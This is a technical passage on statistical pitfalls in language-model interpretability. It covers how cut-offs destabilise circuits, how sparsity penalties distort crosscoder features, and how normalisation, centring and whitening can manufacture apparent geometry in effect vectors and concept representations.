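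Kriegeskorte and colleagues also allow selection on a statistic that is independent of the result when there is no real effect. The activation strength $z_k$ of an SAE feature is a good candidate. Keeping only contexts where $z_k$ exceeds 1, for example, selects places where the feature is strongly active, and the selection doesn't depend on noise in the measured output. Others can apply the same rule to new text before running any ablation.

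### How thresholds make circuits unstable

Much interpretability research applies a cut-off to a whole network at once. For example, researchers search for a circuit, a small part of the network that they think produces one behaviour. They score each edge, or connection between two components, by how much the output changes when they replace its value with the one from an altered input. They then average the scores over many inputs and keep the highest-scoring edges.

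In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026) measured how stable these circuits are. When they computed exact scores for edges in GPT-2 small, the standard deviation of an edge's score across inputs was typically about half the mean, a signal-to-noise ratio of about 2. Exact scores take a lot of computation, so most researchers use gradient-based approximations. With edge attribution patching (EAP), a common approximation, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean, giving a ratio below 1. The variation in the exact scores arises mostly because the model's edges matter more on some inputs than on others, while the increase under EAP comes from the approximation.

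Averaging over inputs reduces this variation, but a threshold magnifies the effect of what remains. For example, an edge with a mean score of 0.11 and a signal-to-noise ratio of 1 has a standard error of 0.011 when averaged over 100 inputs. With a cut-off of 0.10, these small changes in the estimated score would drop the edge from the circuit in about 18% of repetitions.

Méloux and colleagues drew 100 bootstrap resamples, which are new datasets made by sampling the original inputs with replacement, and found a circuit from each. They compared circuits by their Jaccard index, the number of edges two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either. The index averaged 0.561 across three models and three tasks. Two circuits of equal size with that index share about 72% of their edges.

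| Task | GPT-2 small | Llama-3.2-1B | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a year later than the one given | not listed | 0.42 | 0.33 |
| Identifying the indirect object | 0.67 | 0.39 | 0.34 |
| Subject–verb agreement | 1.00 | 0.66 | 0.69 |

Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest a minimum score of 0.8 for calling a circuit stable. Only one of the eight listed cases reaches it, a single-edge circuit with a perfect score. The other seven average 0.50.

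The choice of method also affects which edges survive. On the year task in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, one set of analysis options gave a circuit of 28 edges and another gave one of 10, with a Jaccard index of 0.086 between them. Yet the two circuits' outputs differed from the full model's on similar shares of inputs, 19% and 20%. Checking how well either circuit reproduces the model would therefore not have revealed that most of its edges depended on the analyst's choices.

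These figures do not prove that circuits are arbitrary. For the indirect-object task in the Llama models, the circuits disagreed with the full model on about two thirds of inputs, so their overlap is weak evidence about the model's real mechanism. Datasets freshly drawn from the same source gave a much higher average overlap of 0.79. In theory, fresh datasets of equal size should vary about as much as bootstrap resamples, so the two experiments probably differed in some other way, and 0.561 may overstate the instability. The circuits for a task may also share a stable core of edges. Across 330 circuits made with many different settings for the year task in GPT-2 small, only 464 of the 32,491 possible edges appeared, and a handful appeared in more than 80% of the circuits. An analyst can report how often each edge survives resampling instead of presenting one circuit as the answer.

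### A cut-off hidden in a training penalty

Sometimes thresholding happens before the analyst sees any results. A crosscoder is a sparse autoencoder trained on two models at once, typically a base model and a version fine-tuned for chat. Each feature $j$ has one activation strength $f_j$, shared by both models, and a separate decoder vector for each model, $d_j^{\text{base}}$ and $d_j^{\text{chat}}$. If the base vector has length zero, the analyst may naturally conclude that fine-tuning created the feature.

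Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, showed that this conclusion is often wrong. The usual training loss adds a sparsity penalty, known as an L1 penalty, for each feature:

$$f_j\left(\lVert d_j^{\text{base}}\rVert + \lVert d_j^{\text{chat}}\rVert\right)$$

The penalty can make it cheaper to drop a small contribution than to represent it. In a simplified case, a feature always fires at strength 1 and contributes an amount $a$ to a model's activations. The crosscoder chooses the decoder length $d$ that minimises $(a-d)^2 + \lambda d$, where $\lambda$ is the strength of the penalty. The solution is

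$$d = \max(0,\; a - \lambda/2)$$

With $\lambda = 0.6$, a contribution of 1 in the chat model becomes 0.7, and a contribution of 0.3 in the base model becomes zero. The penalty acts as a fixed cut-off at a magnitude of 0.3. A feature that is 30% as strong in the base model as in the chat model therefore appears to be absent from the base model.

Minder and colleagues call this failure complete shrinkage. The missing contribution ends up in the crosscoder's reconstruction error for the base model. In the other failure, latent decoupling, the crosscoder reconstructs the concept in the base model but uses different features. For example, it may learn one feature for the chat model and a duplicate for the base model. Because the penalty adds the two lengths, it is no larger for the duplicates than for one shared feature.

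Their test, latent scaling, asks how much of a supposedly chat-only feature is present in the base model's activations $h^{\text{base}}$. It finds the multiple of the feature that fits them best:

$$\beta_j^{\text{base}} = \arg\min_\beta \sum_i \left\lVert \beta f_j(x_i)\, d_j^{\text{chat}} - h^{\text{base}}(x_i)\right\rVert^2$$

Dividing by the same quantity for the chat model gives a ratio near 0 for a feature found only in the chat model, and near 1 for one the models share equally. Minder and colleagues tell the failures apart by repeating the fit on two parts of the activations, the reconstruction error and the reconstruction. A high ratio for the error indicates shrinkage, and a high ratio for the reconstruction indicates decoupling. They count a feature as truly chat-specific if the error ratio is below 0.2 and the reconstruction ratio is below 0.5.

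On Gemma-2-2B and its chat version, the standard crosscoder produced 3,176 features that looked chat-only, and most of them failed this test. Minder and colleagues then trained a crosscoder with BatchTopK, which replaces the penalty with a rule that keeps only the strongest feature activations across a batch of inputs. This rule doesn't push small decoder vectors towards zero, and duplicate features waste some of the limited number of activations it keeps. More of the 3,176 features ranked most chat-specific in this crosscoder passed the test than of the 3,176 from the standard one, at every cut-off they set for the two ratios.

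They also tested the rankings by intervention. Adding chat features to the base model's activations and running the result through the rest of the chat model should bring the output closer to the chat model's. For the BatchTopK crosscoder, the half of the 3,176 features with the most one-sided decoder lengths closed 50% of the gap, measured over the first nine response tokens, and the other half closed 6%. For the standard crosscoder, the most one-sided half did no better than the rest. With all their features included, both crosscoders closed 78% of the gap. The two crosscoders had captured about the same amount of information, but decoder lengths identified the chat-specific features only in the BatchTopK version.

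A top-k rule such as BatchTopK can leave out features exclusive to one model, a different error from that of the L1 penalty, which made shared features look exclusive. Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026) argue in *Delta-Crosscoder* that features common to both models fill most of the k places, so the crosscoder misses rare and small changes from narrow fine-tuning, such as training a model to hide one particular word. Their version reserves 80% of the dictionary for features that are not shared and trains them to predict the difference between the models. In ten narrowly fine-tuned models, they used it to find features that changed the trained behaviour when amplified or suppressed.

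### What discarding small weights costs

All these rules assume that the analyst is filtering on the right quantity. Turner, Wu and Batson at Anthropic tested this assumption on a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters (*Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Transformer Circuits Thread, 2026). They rewrote the model as 331 million "virtual weights", which give the direct influence of each token, position or feature on others and on the output. Because the network has to represent many such connections in a small number of dimensions, some of them, called interference weights, are side effects that do nothing useful or even do harm.

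The largest weight from the token "IN" to the output promotes "utions", which never follows "IN" anywhere in the training data. Turner and colleagues therefore ranked weights by their effectiveness, an estimate of how much the output probabilities would change without them. For a weight $w$ leading directly to the logit of token $j$, it is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,w^2\;\mathbb{E}\!\left[s^2\,p_j(1-p_j)\right]$$

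where $s$ is the strength of the source and $p_j$ the probability of the token. At $s = 1$, a weight of 3 towards a token with probability 0.00001 scores 0.000045. A weight of 0.5 towards a token with probability 0.3 scores 0.026, almost 600 times as much. The weight to "utions" scored about a thousand times lower than the most effective weights from "IN".

Discarding the 70% of the model's weights with the least effect on its output raised the loss by about 0.01 nats (natural-logarithm units), and discarding 85% raised it by 0.07. For comparison, training had lowered the loss by 4.94 nats relative to random guessing. Discarding the same share of weights by smallest raw size raised the loss far more. Most small effects in this model are therefore safe to ignore, as long as "small" is measured by the effect on the output.

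There was no obvious place to put the cut-off between weights that matter and weights that don't, because effectiveness varied smoothly over ten orders of magnitude. In a random sample, nearly half of the weights helped the model on average, most of them very slightly. Turner and colleagues estimate that 2.4% of the weights supply 90% of the total help, and 13.6% supply 99%. With a billion tokens of data, even a negligible effect can be statistically significant, so they also compared effects with a fixed value of 0.000000015 nats per weight, which is an equal share of the 4.94 nats.

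Removing many weights together can also have a different effect from removing each alone. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) handles this by testing the model with only its top $k$ weights and plotting the loss over a range of $k$. In a toy model of interference, keeping only the top weights from the best ranking gave a lower loss than keeping them all, so some of the discarded weights had been raising the loss.

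### What to report

A result that depends on a filter needs the retained share, the effect among the retained contexts, and both of these over a range of cut-offs. The first two are linked by a simple identity, where $r$ is the retained share:

$$\text{overall mean} = r \times \text{mean of kept} + (1-r) \times \text{mean of dropped}$$

With a numerical-zero cut-off the last term is practically zero, so readers can recover the overall mean themselves. With a higher cut-off they can't, and the analyst has to state it. In the example with a true mean of 0.1, the 16% of estimates above 0.2 account for only 40% of the total effect. Changing the cut-off gives:

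| Cut-off | Retained share | Average of survivors |
|---|---|---|
| none | 100% | 0.10 |
| 0 | 84% | 0.13 |
| 0.1 | 50% | 0.18 |
| 0.2 | 16% | 0.25 |
| 0.3 | 2.3% | 0.34 |

The effect grows with the cut-off, which is visible in the whole table but not in a single row. Both an artefact and real variation between contexts can produce this pattern, so a second measurement of the survivors is still needed to tell them apart.

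*Lessons from a catalogue of 6674 brain recordings* uses the term "vibration of the effect" for how much a result changes under arbitrary choices such as the cut-off. The analyst should fix the range of cut-offs before looking at the results. The range should start at numerical zero, include the noise floor, and stop before too few contexts pass to give a reliable mean. If only three of the 64 contexts pass, the mean cosine averages only three pairs, and a value of 0.95 could easily be luck.

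## How dividing effects by their own length creates apparent geometry

In the earlier example, ablating a feature changed the output in 14 of 64 contexts, and the mean cosine similarity of those 14 effects was 0.95. Suppose the other 50 contexts had shown a little rounding error instead of exact zeros. A numerical-zero cut-off would then keep all 64. Dividing by length would make the rounding errors as long as the real effects, and the mean cosine would fall to about 0.04. The feature would seem to push the output in a different direction in each context, even though the network had not changed.

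Noise can also make a feature with no effect look perfectly consistent. The outcome depends on how large the noise is relative to the signal and how it is spread over the possible directions.

### The expected cosine between two noisy effects

Suppose a feature has the same true effect in every context, of length $s$ in a fixed direction $u$, and each measurement adds noise:

$$\Delta_a = s\,u + \varepsilon_a, \qquad \Delta_b = s\,u + \varepsilon_b$$

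The noise averages zero, is independent between contexts and has covariance matrix $\Sigma$. The trace of that matrix, $\mathrm{tr}\,\Sigma$, is the sum of the noise variances in all directions, which equals the expected squared length of the noise. The dot product of the two effects is

$$\Delta_a\cdot\Delta_b = s^2 + s\,u\cdot\varepsilon_b + s\,u\cdot\varepsilon_a + \varepsilon_a\cdot\varepsilon_b$$

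The last three terms average zero, so the expected dot product is $s^2$. The expected squared length of each effect is $s^2 + \mathrm{tr}\,\Sigma$, because noise always adds to it. Dividing one by the other gives

$$\mathbb{E}[\cos(\Delta_a,\Delta_b)] \approx \frac{s^2}{s^2+\mathrm{tr}\,\Sigma}$$

With $\mathrm{tr}\,\Sigma = 1$, the expected cosine between two measured effects is 0.5 for a signal of length 1 and 0.01 for a signal of length 0.1. In the second case, two measured effects are typically almost at right angles, even though the feature's true effect is the same in every context.

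The formula is approximate because the average of a ratio is not the ratio of the averages, but the error is usually small. Even with Gaussian noise in a single dimension, the formula gives 0.5 for $s = 1$ and the exact answer is 0.47. Varshney (2026), in *Cosine Similarity Is Not Evidence*, tested an equivalent formula in 11 simulated settings with up to 4,096 dimensions and found it was never off by more than 0.0015. Varshney describes it as the vector form of a correction that the psychologist Charles Spearman published in 1904, when he showed that unreliable measurements make correlations look weaker than they are.

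High cosines are also hard to interpret without the sample size. Varshney studied the "refusal direction", the difference between a model's average activations on harmful and harmless prompts. Another study had reported a cosine of 0.996 between this direction before and after compressing a model, but did not give the number of prompts. In the model Varshney measured, two estimates from separate halves of 256 prompts per class had a cosine between 0.978 and 0.994, depending on the layer, without any compression. When Varshney compressed the model's weights to 4 bits, the cosine between the directions before and after compression was 0.965, compared with 0.980 between split halves within the compressed model. That gap was more than twice the spread of the split-half values, so compression had probably rotated the direction.

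### A common direction from a shared offset

The derivation assumed that the noise averages zero. If every measurement also contains the same small error $b$, a feature with no effect at all has an expected cosine of

$$\frac{\lVert b\rVert^2}{\lVert b\rVert^2+\mathrm{tr}\,\Sigma}$$

If every effect contains the same offset of length 0.001 plus independent random noise of length 0.0003, the average cosine similarity between two effects is about 0.92. After normalisation, this looks like a highly consistent feature, and the reader can no longer see the best evidence against it, which is that every effect is only about 0.001 long. Collecting more contexts makes the artefact more convincing, because the noise averages out but the offset doesn't.

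A mismatched baseline is a likely source of such an offset, as is a uniform shift of the logits if the analyst has not centred them. Rounding is a less likely source, at least in the models Khatri tested, where the batch noise had no consistent direction.

Researchers can detect an offset by running a control intervention through the same pipeline. If the control effects point in the same direction as the feature's effects, that direction is not specific to the feature.

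### How similar are two pieces of noise?

Even when noise averages zero, individual pairs of noise vectors have non-zero cosines. Their typical size depends on the participation ratio, which measures how many dimensions a cloud uses. Let $\lambda_i$ be the eigenvalues of $\Sigma$, the variances along the cloud's principal directions. Then

$$\mathrm{PR} = \frac{\left(\sum_i\lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i\lambda_i^2} = \frac{(\mathrm{tr}\,\Sigma)^2}{\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma^2)}$$

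Ten equal eigenvalues give a participation ratio of 10, and making them unequal lowers it. For independent noise vectors, the average of $(\varepsilon_a\cdot\varepsilon_b)^2$ is $\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma^2)$, and each vector has squared length of about $\mathrm{tr}\,\Sigma$. The typical (root-mean-square) cosine is therefore

$$\frac{\sqrt{\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma^2)}}{\mathrm{tr}\,\Sigma} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{\mathrm{PR}}}$$

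*Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples* (2025) uses the same relationship in reverse, defining the participation ratio through the average squared dot product between pairs of points.

A participation ratio of 10 gives a typical cosine of 0.32, while a ratio of 2,304, the width of Gemma-2-2B's activations, gives 0.021. A cosine of 0.2 between two effects is therefore unremarkable at a ratio of 10, where more than half of all noise pairs would be at least that far from zero. At a ratio of 2,304, the same cosine is nearly ten standard deviations from zero.

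The participation ratio that matters is the noise's, which the analyst has to estimate from control effects. An estimate from few contexts will be too low. In *LeJEPA Features Are Not Isotropic, and Should Not Be* (2026), 256 samples of perfectly even noise in 64 dimensions have a participation ratio of only about 51, rather than 64.

Noise with a low participation ratio also produces a misleading low-dimensional subspace. If all the noise lies in ten directions, so do all the normalised effects, and a principal component analysis will find ten strong components and no others. The subspace is present in the data, but it describes the measurement error. If the noise follows the main directions of the activations, as Khatri's does, the subspace could be mistaken for one that the model uses.

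Noise that is spread evenly has the opposite effect and can hide a real common direction in what looks like a diffuse cloud. With $s = 0.1$ and $\mathrm{tr}\,\Sigma = 1$ in 2,304 dimensions, the mean cosine is 0.01 and individual pairs scatter around it by 0.021, so almost any plot would look structureless. But 64 contexts give 2,016 pairs, and for pure noise the standard error of their mean is

$$\frac{0.021}{\sqrt{2{,}016}} \approx 0.0005$$

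The observed mean cosine of 0.01 is about 20 times the standard error, so it is strong evidence of a shared direction here, provided that controls rule out an offset. If the noise had a participation ratio of 10, the standard error would be 0.007 and the same signal would be undetectable.

Hoang and colleagues use the mean cosine over all pairs to test whether a feature has one consistent direction. They warn that a low score could mean the effects are opposed, fall into several groups or really are diffuse. Noise could also produce a low score, because they kept any effect whose length in logit space exceeded $10^{-12}$ but ran the model in bfloat16, whose rounding errors are far larger.

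### How the output matrix reshapes noise

Noise that is even inside a network becomes uneven in the logits. The last step of a language model multiplies the final activations by an output matrix $W_U$, so an internal change $\delta$ becomes a logit change $\Delta = W_U\delta$. The dot product of two logit changes is

$$\Delta_a\cdot\Delta_b = \delta_a^\top G\,\delta_b, \qquad G = W_U^\top W_U$$

Hoang and colleagues use this identity to calculate cosines in logit space without storing a number for every token in the vocabulary.

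The matrix stretches some directions more than others, and the stretch factors are its singular values $\sigma_i$. Internal noise with equal variance in every direction ends up with variances proportional to $\sigma_i^2$, and its participation ratio becomes

$$\mathrm{PR} = \frac{\left(\sum_i\sigma_i^2\right)^2}{\sum_i\sigma_i^4}$$

Suppose the matrix stretches 10 of 2,304 directions by a factor of 20 and leaves the rest unchanged. The participation ratio drops from 2,304 to about 25, and the typical cosine between two noise vectors rises from 0.02 to 0.2. An analyst who assumed 2,304 equally scaled dimensions would think a cosine of 0.2 was very unlikely to arise by chance, even though it is typical of noise here.

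This stretching also makes the length of a logit change an imperfect measure of its effect on the prediction. Xu (2026), in *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction*, changed the final activations of ten language models along the 5% of directions that the output matrix stretches least. These changes moved the logits less than random activation changes of the same length did, but on average they changed the predicted probabilities several times as much. Euclidean length counts every token equally, while the prediction depends mostly on a few plausible ones. If "cup" and "glass" are equally likely, slightly raising one logit and lowering the other shifts the prediction, while a change of the same length to the logits of two implausible tokens has almost no effect on it.

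Individual documents vary a lot around this average, though. In Xu's data, the total change in prediction exceeded that of the random changes in only 47–68% of documents, depending on the model. Still, a filter on logit length could discard some effects that decide between the two leading candidates.

### Circles that any data would produce

Dividing effects by their own length produces some shapes regardless of the data. A single number divided by its absolute value is either +1 or −1, so one-dimensional noise becomes two clusters, each a single point. Two-dimensional vectors divided by their lengths lie on a circle, and three-dimensional ones lie on a sphere. An analyst who reduces a set of effects to two principal components and then normalises them will therefore get a circle whatever the feature does.

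Dividing by length does not determine where on the circle the points fall. If contexts about Monday sit next to those about Tuesday, and so on around the week, that order needs another explanation. Near-equal lengths before normalisation are weaker evidence than they appear, because high-dimensional noise vectors also have nearly equal lengths. For Gaussian noise, the relative spread in length is about $1/\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{PR}}$, where PR is the participation ratio. This is about 1.5% when PR is 2,304.

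Filtering can also create apparent circles. Bird (2025), in *Emergence of Quantised Representations Isolated to Anisotropic Functions*, plots activations on two-dimensional planes and deliberately keeps their lengths. The method includes only vectors within about 41 degrees of the plane, which often excludes vectors near the origin. Many of the plots therefore have an empty circle in the middle, which Bird identifies as an artefact.

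### Shares of a total

Analysts often divide non-negative scores by their sum, for instance to report what share of a behaviour each attention head accounts for. The shares then lie on a simplex, which is a line segment for two heads, a triangle for three and a tetrahedron for four. A triangular plot of three shares is therefore a product of the division and not a discovery about the network, just as two-dimensional vectors lie on a circle once they are divided by their lengths.

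Dividing by the sum, which statisticians call closure, also creates correlations. The shares $c_j$ always add up to 1, so their total never varies, and for every head

$$\mathrm{Var}(c_j) + \sum_{k\neq j}\mathrm{Cov}(c_j, c_k) = 0$$

Shares sum to one, so any share that varies must have a negative covariance with at least one other. If the raw scores are independent and identically distributed, the correlation between any two of $n$ shares is $-1/(n-1)$, which makes unrelated heads appear to compete. The correlation is −1 for two heads, −0.5 for three and −0.11 for ten.

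If the raw scores vary by different amounts, some of the false correlations can be positive. Schwager, Mallick and colleagues (2017), in *A Bayesian method for detecting pairwise associations in compositional data*, derive an approximation for independent scores with variances $\sigma_j^2$:

$$\mathrm{Cov}(c_j,c_k) \approx \frac{1}{M^2}\left[\omega_j\omega_k\sum_l\sigma_l^2 - \omega_j\sigma_k^2 - \omega_k\sigma_j^2\right]$$

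Here $M$ is the sum of the mean scores and $\omega_j$ is head $j$'s part of it. Take three independent heads, each with a mean score of 10, with standard deviations of 1, 1 and 4. The first two shares have a correlation of about +0.57, and each has a correlation of −0.89 with the third. Swings in the third head's score shrink and stretch the other two shares together, which makes the first two heads appear to cooperate against the third even though all three are independent.

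Karl Pearson described the underlying problem in 1897. As *Testing the relation between percentage change and baseline value* recounts, he showed that if $x$, $y$ and $z$ are unrelated but equally variable relative to their means, the ratios $x/z$ and $y/z$ have a correlation of about 0.5, because half of the variation in each ratio comes from their shared divisor, $z$. G. Udny Yule's textbook *An Introduction to the theory of statistics* illustrates this with bones. If someone groups measurements of three bones at random and divides two of them by the third, the ratios will still be correlated. Pearson wanted researchers who used such ratios to always state how much correlation the division had produced.

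His observation is also the starting point of compositional data analysis, according to *Proportionality*. This branch of statistics treats shares as carrying only relative information and usually works with the logarithms of their ratios. One common transformation takes the logarithm of each share and subtracts the average of the logarithms. It works poorly for small effects, because zero has no logarithm and a fall from 0.0002 to 0.0001 counts as much as a fall from 0.2 to 0.1.

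Interpretability researchers rarely need to normalise effects before correlating them, because ablating attention heads gives them the raw scores. Microbiologists who sequence bacterial DNA often get only proportions. When proportions are unavoidable, shuffling the data is a good way to check whether a pattern is an artefact. *Inferring Correlation Networks from Genomic Survey Data* reports that one type of bacterium was negatively correlated with many others in real data, and that the same pattern appeared in randomly shuffled data with similar abundances but no real correlations.

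*A comparison of methods for analysing compositional data* argues that people apply Pearson's warning too widely. The artefact he described arises only when the divisor varies. If the total is constant, as with the hours in a day, dividing by it only changes the units. Attention weights are similar because the model itself makes them add up to 1, so a negative correlation between them comes from a constraint in the network rather than from the analysis.

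Dividing effect vectors by their lengths can create false variation, because the lengths differ between contexts. Suppose ablating a feature always lowers the logit of token A by 0.3, and raises that of token B by 0.1 to 3, depending on the context. After normalisation, A's entry ranges from −0.95 to −0.10. The effect on A appears to depend strongly on context and to weaken as the effect on B grows, although the change in A's logit was constant.

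### Why researchers normalise anyway

Direction is still worth studying. A researcher who wants to use a feature to steer a model can choose the strength freely, and mainly needs to know which outputs the feature will make more likely.

Using raw effects also has a serious weakness. If one effect has length 100 and the other 63 have length 1, the large one contributes 99.4% of the total squared length, so a principal component analysis of the raw effects would mostly describe the context that produced it.

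For decades, statisticians have reduced the influence of outliers by centring the data, projecting every point onto a unit sphere and computing the covariance there. Raymaekers and Rousseeuw explain in *A generalized spatial sign covariance matrix* (2018) that this preserves the principal directions and their order if the data are elliptical, meaning that the cloud is a stretched sphere. It changes the relative variances along those directions. With variances of 9 and 1 in two dimensions, the first direction has 90% of the variance before normalisation and 75% after, so the cloud looks rounder than it is.

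Effect clouds that mix signal and noise are often not elliptical, and dividing each effect by its length can then reverse the order of the principal directions. For example, if ten effects of length 1 point along one axis and 90 effects of length 0.01 point along another, the second axis has 0.09% of the total squared length before normalisation and 90% after it.

Raymaekers and Rousseeuw compared full normalisation with five alternatives and found that only full normalisation gave extra weight to points near the centre. In their simulations, leaving the inner half of the points alone and pulling in only the distant ones worked best. The simplest version caps each length at roughly the median. The median can be a bad choice for ablation effects, because if most contexts contain only noise, the median length is the length of the noise, and capping there would shrink the real effects to the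 same size. A cap well above the noise floor would still limit outliers without doing this.

### Comparing the remedies

The remedies give quite different results for the 64 contexts at the start of this section. We assume that the noise has a squared length of 1 in every context, and that 14 contexts have a true effect of squared length 19 while the other 50 have none.

| Method | Expected result |
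|---|---|
| Normalise all 64 effects | mean cosine 0.04 |
| Normalise only effects above the noise floor | mean cosine 0.95 in 14 contexts |
| Weight each pair by the product of its lengths | weighted mean cosine 0.28 |
| Correct the lengths using independent repeats | cosine near 1 in 14 contexts, no measurable effect in 50 |

Normalising only the effects above the noise floor is the easiest method to explain, and it works well here because the real effects are more than four times as long as the noise. It works less well when the lengths of the real effects and the noise overlap, and the share of effects retained should be reported with the results. The analyst should apply the cut-off explicitly instead of relying on software. *Denoising Cosine Similarity* (2023) notes that PyTorch's cosine function puts a lower limit of $10^{-8}$ on the denominator by default. A zero effect therefore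 gets a cosine of 0 with every effect, and the function gives no error message.

Weighting avoids a sharp cut-off. The weighted mean is

$$\frac{\sum_{a\neq b} m_a m_b\cos(\Delta_a,\Delta_b)}{\sum_{a\neq b} m_a m_b} = \frac{\sum_{a\neq b}\Delta_a\cdot\Delta_b}{\sum_{a\neq b} m_a m_b}$$

where $m$ is the length of each effect. Short effects count for less, but 50 of them still drag the average down to 0.28, and one huge effect can dominate it, as with raw data.

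Independent repeats remove the bias itself. Noise inflates a squared length because it multiplies the noise by itself. If the analyst measures each context twice, the dot product of the two measurements contains no such term:

$$\mathbb{E}[\Delta_{a,1}\cdot\Delta_{a,2}] = s_a^2$$

Using these estimates in the denominator of the cosine brings it close to 1 for effects that share a direction. If the feature's effect really differs between contexts, the differences appear in both measurements and the corrected cosine stays below 1.

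*Comparing representational geometries using whitened unbiased-distance-matrix similarity* (2020) finds that splitting the data in two can double the variance of squared-distance estimates, though the increase is smaller with more splits. The noise must also be independent. *Centered Kernel Distance* (2026) shows that noise shared within a trial can make two systems look either more or less similar than they are, and that multiplying measurements from different trials avoids this. It does not remove an offset common to all trials, so controls are still needed even with repeated measurements.

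If the noise variance is known, an analyst can subtract it from the squared length instead. Varshney simulated this in 2,048 dimensions, with true separations of 3.0 and 0.5 between two groups. The uncorrected estimates were 5.00 and 4.03, even though the true separations differed sixfold. The corrected estimates were 2.99 and 0.44. In 31% of runs with the weaker signal, the corrected squared length was negative, and Varshney set it to zero. Such an effect has no usable direction, and normalising the uncorrected estimate to get one would bring back the original problem.

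Whichever method the analyst chooses, readers need to see the raw and normalised results together. Varshney recommends pairing every measure that ignores scale with one that depends on it, and Hoang and colleagues report the variation in the size of a feature's effect separately from the shape of its normalised cloud. A pair of plots works well for this. The raw plot shows the noise floor as a circle, and the normalised plot colours each point by its original length. A cluster on the normalised plot is probably noise if its points come from inside that circle.

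## Centring, whitening and dominant coordinates

Subtracting a mean or equalising variances changes an effect's direction, whereas dividing the effect by its own length does not. These changes can make nearly identical vectors perpendicular or even opposite. Whitening in particular is central to a dispute over whether language models arrange concepts at right angles.

### What subtracting a mean removes

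Suppose ablating a feature changes two logits by (3, 0.1) in one context and by (3, −0.1) in another. The two effects are almost the same, with a cosine similarity of 0.998. Centring removes the part they share by subtracting their mean, (3, 0), which leaves (0, 0.1) and (0, −0.1), with a cosine similarity of −1.

More contexts don't solve this. Centred vectors add up to zero, so if $n$ of them have equal lengths, their mean cosine is always $-1/(n-1)$. For 64 contexts that is −0.016, whatever the feature does. An effect cloud has a meaningful origin, because zero means no effect, and an analyst who wants to know whether a feature pushes consistently in one direction should keep it. (Subtracting the average logit change within each effect vector is a different operation, and harmless.)

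Unembedding vectors have no meaningful origin. The unembedding vector $\gamma(y)$ of a token $y$ is its row of the output matrix, and the token's logit is the dot product of $\gamma(y)$ with the final activation. Adding one fixed vector to every $\gamma(y)$ changes all the logits by the same amount, so the mean of these vectors does not affect the prediction.

In *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel*, Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira (2026) centre unembedding vectors and then divide them by their lengths to find the tokens most closely associated with each attention head. Normalising reduced the scores of tokens that were hard to interpret, and centring first preserved properties related to how likely the model is to generate each token. The order matters. If the mean is (10, 0), centring and then normalising turns (10, 0.1) into (0, 1), while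 normalising first and then centring leaves about (0, 0.01).

### Whitening a small direction

Take four effects, (10, 0.1), (10, −0.1), (−10, 0.1) and (−10, −0.1). Their mean is zero, and their variances are 100 along the first axis and 0.01 along the second. Whitening multiplies each effect by the inverse square root of the covariance matrix:

$$\Sigma^{-1/2} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.1 & 0 \\ 0 & 10 \end{pmatrix}$$

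| | Before whitening | After whitening |
|---|---|---|
| First effect | (10, 0.1) | (1, 1) |
| Second effect | (10, −0.1) | (1, −1) |
| Cosine between them | 0.9998 | 0 |
| Second axis's share of the variance | 0.01% | 50% |
| Participation ratio | 1.0002 | 2 |

If the second coordinate of a two-dimensional cloud is rounding error, rounding error makes up half of the variance after whitening. The participation ratio also stops being informative, because a fully whitened cloud always has equal variance in every dimension.

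Dividing each coordinate by its standard deviation would give the same result as whitening here, but not when coordinates are correlated. If two logits each have a variance of 1 and their correlation is 0.98, standardising changes nothing, but whitening enlarges their difference about tenfold relative to their sum.

Whitening does the most damage when there are fewer effects than dimensions. Some directions then have no variance, so analysts use a pseudo-inverse, which leaves them out. If an analyst centres $n$ linearly independent effects and then whitens them by their own covariance, every pair has a cosine of exactly $-1/(n-1)$, and the points form a regular simplex, in which all points are the same distance apart. Whitening 64 effects in the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma-2-2B's activations will therefore produce the same simplex for any feature, or for noise.

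It partly helps to add a constant to every variance before inverting, ideally one close to the noise variance. In the four-effect example, adding 1 turns (10, 0.1) into about (0.995, 0.0995), so the weak coordinate stays about a tenth the size of the strong one.

### Concepts at right angles

Park, Choe and colleagues (2024), in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, made whitening part of a theory of how models represent categories. Their argument starts from steering. If a vector $\ell_{\text{animal}}$ stands for "animal", adding it to the final activation should make animal words more likely without changing the odds of a mammal word against a bird word. They proved that ideal concept vectors with this property satisfy

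$$\ell_{\text{animal}} \cdot (\ell_{\text{mammal}} - \ell_{\text{animal}}) = 0$$

The vector for "mammal" is then the vector for "animal" plus a perpendicular vector that narrows it to mammals. The members of a category, such as mammal, bird and fish, become the corners of a polytope, which is a simplex for what Park and colleagues call natural categories.

The dot product in this formula applies to whitened vectors:

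$$g(y) = \mathrm{Cov}(\gamma)^{-1/2}\left(\gamma(y) - \mathbb{E}[\gamma]\right)$$

Park and colleagues chose this transformation because they had earlier argued for an inner product that makes concepts perpendicular if they can vary independently, such as the language of a word and the sex of the person it refers to. They took 593 noun concepts and 364 verb concepts from WordNet, a database that arranges English words in a hierarchy, and estimated a vector for each in the model Gemma-2B. The cosines between $\ell_{\text{child}} - \ell_{\text{parent}}$ and $\ell_{\text{parent}}$ were close to zero, and plots of animal words showed the predicted right angles and simplices.

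Critics then ran the same code on emotion words, where they expected joy and sadness to point in opposite directions, and on five nonsense categories of about 100 unrelated words each. They also replaced Gemma's unembedding matrix with random numbers. The plots looked much the same in all three tests.

### Why nonsense categories pass

The critics' explanation depends on whether the number of tokens, $k$, exceeds the number of dimensions, $n$. If it doesn't, whitening can make all the tokens perpendicular, and any invented hierarchy then obeys the formula. Suppose the whitened vectors of "spoon", "Tuesday" and "violet" are perpendicular and have length 1. Suppose also that a parent category contains all three, a child category contains only "spoon", and each category is represented by its average. The dot product of parent and child is 1/3, and so is the squared length of the parent, so the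 parent is perpendicular to the child minus the parent. The critics' example adds the vectors instead of averaging them, which breaks the relation, but averages match Park and colleagues' definition. Centring prevents the angles from being exactly 90 degrees, because the cosines become $-1/(k-1)$, as in the regular simplex above.

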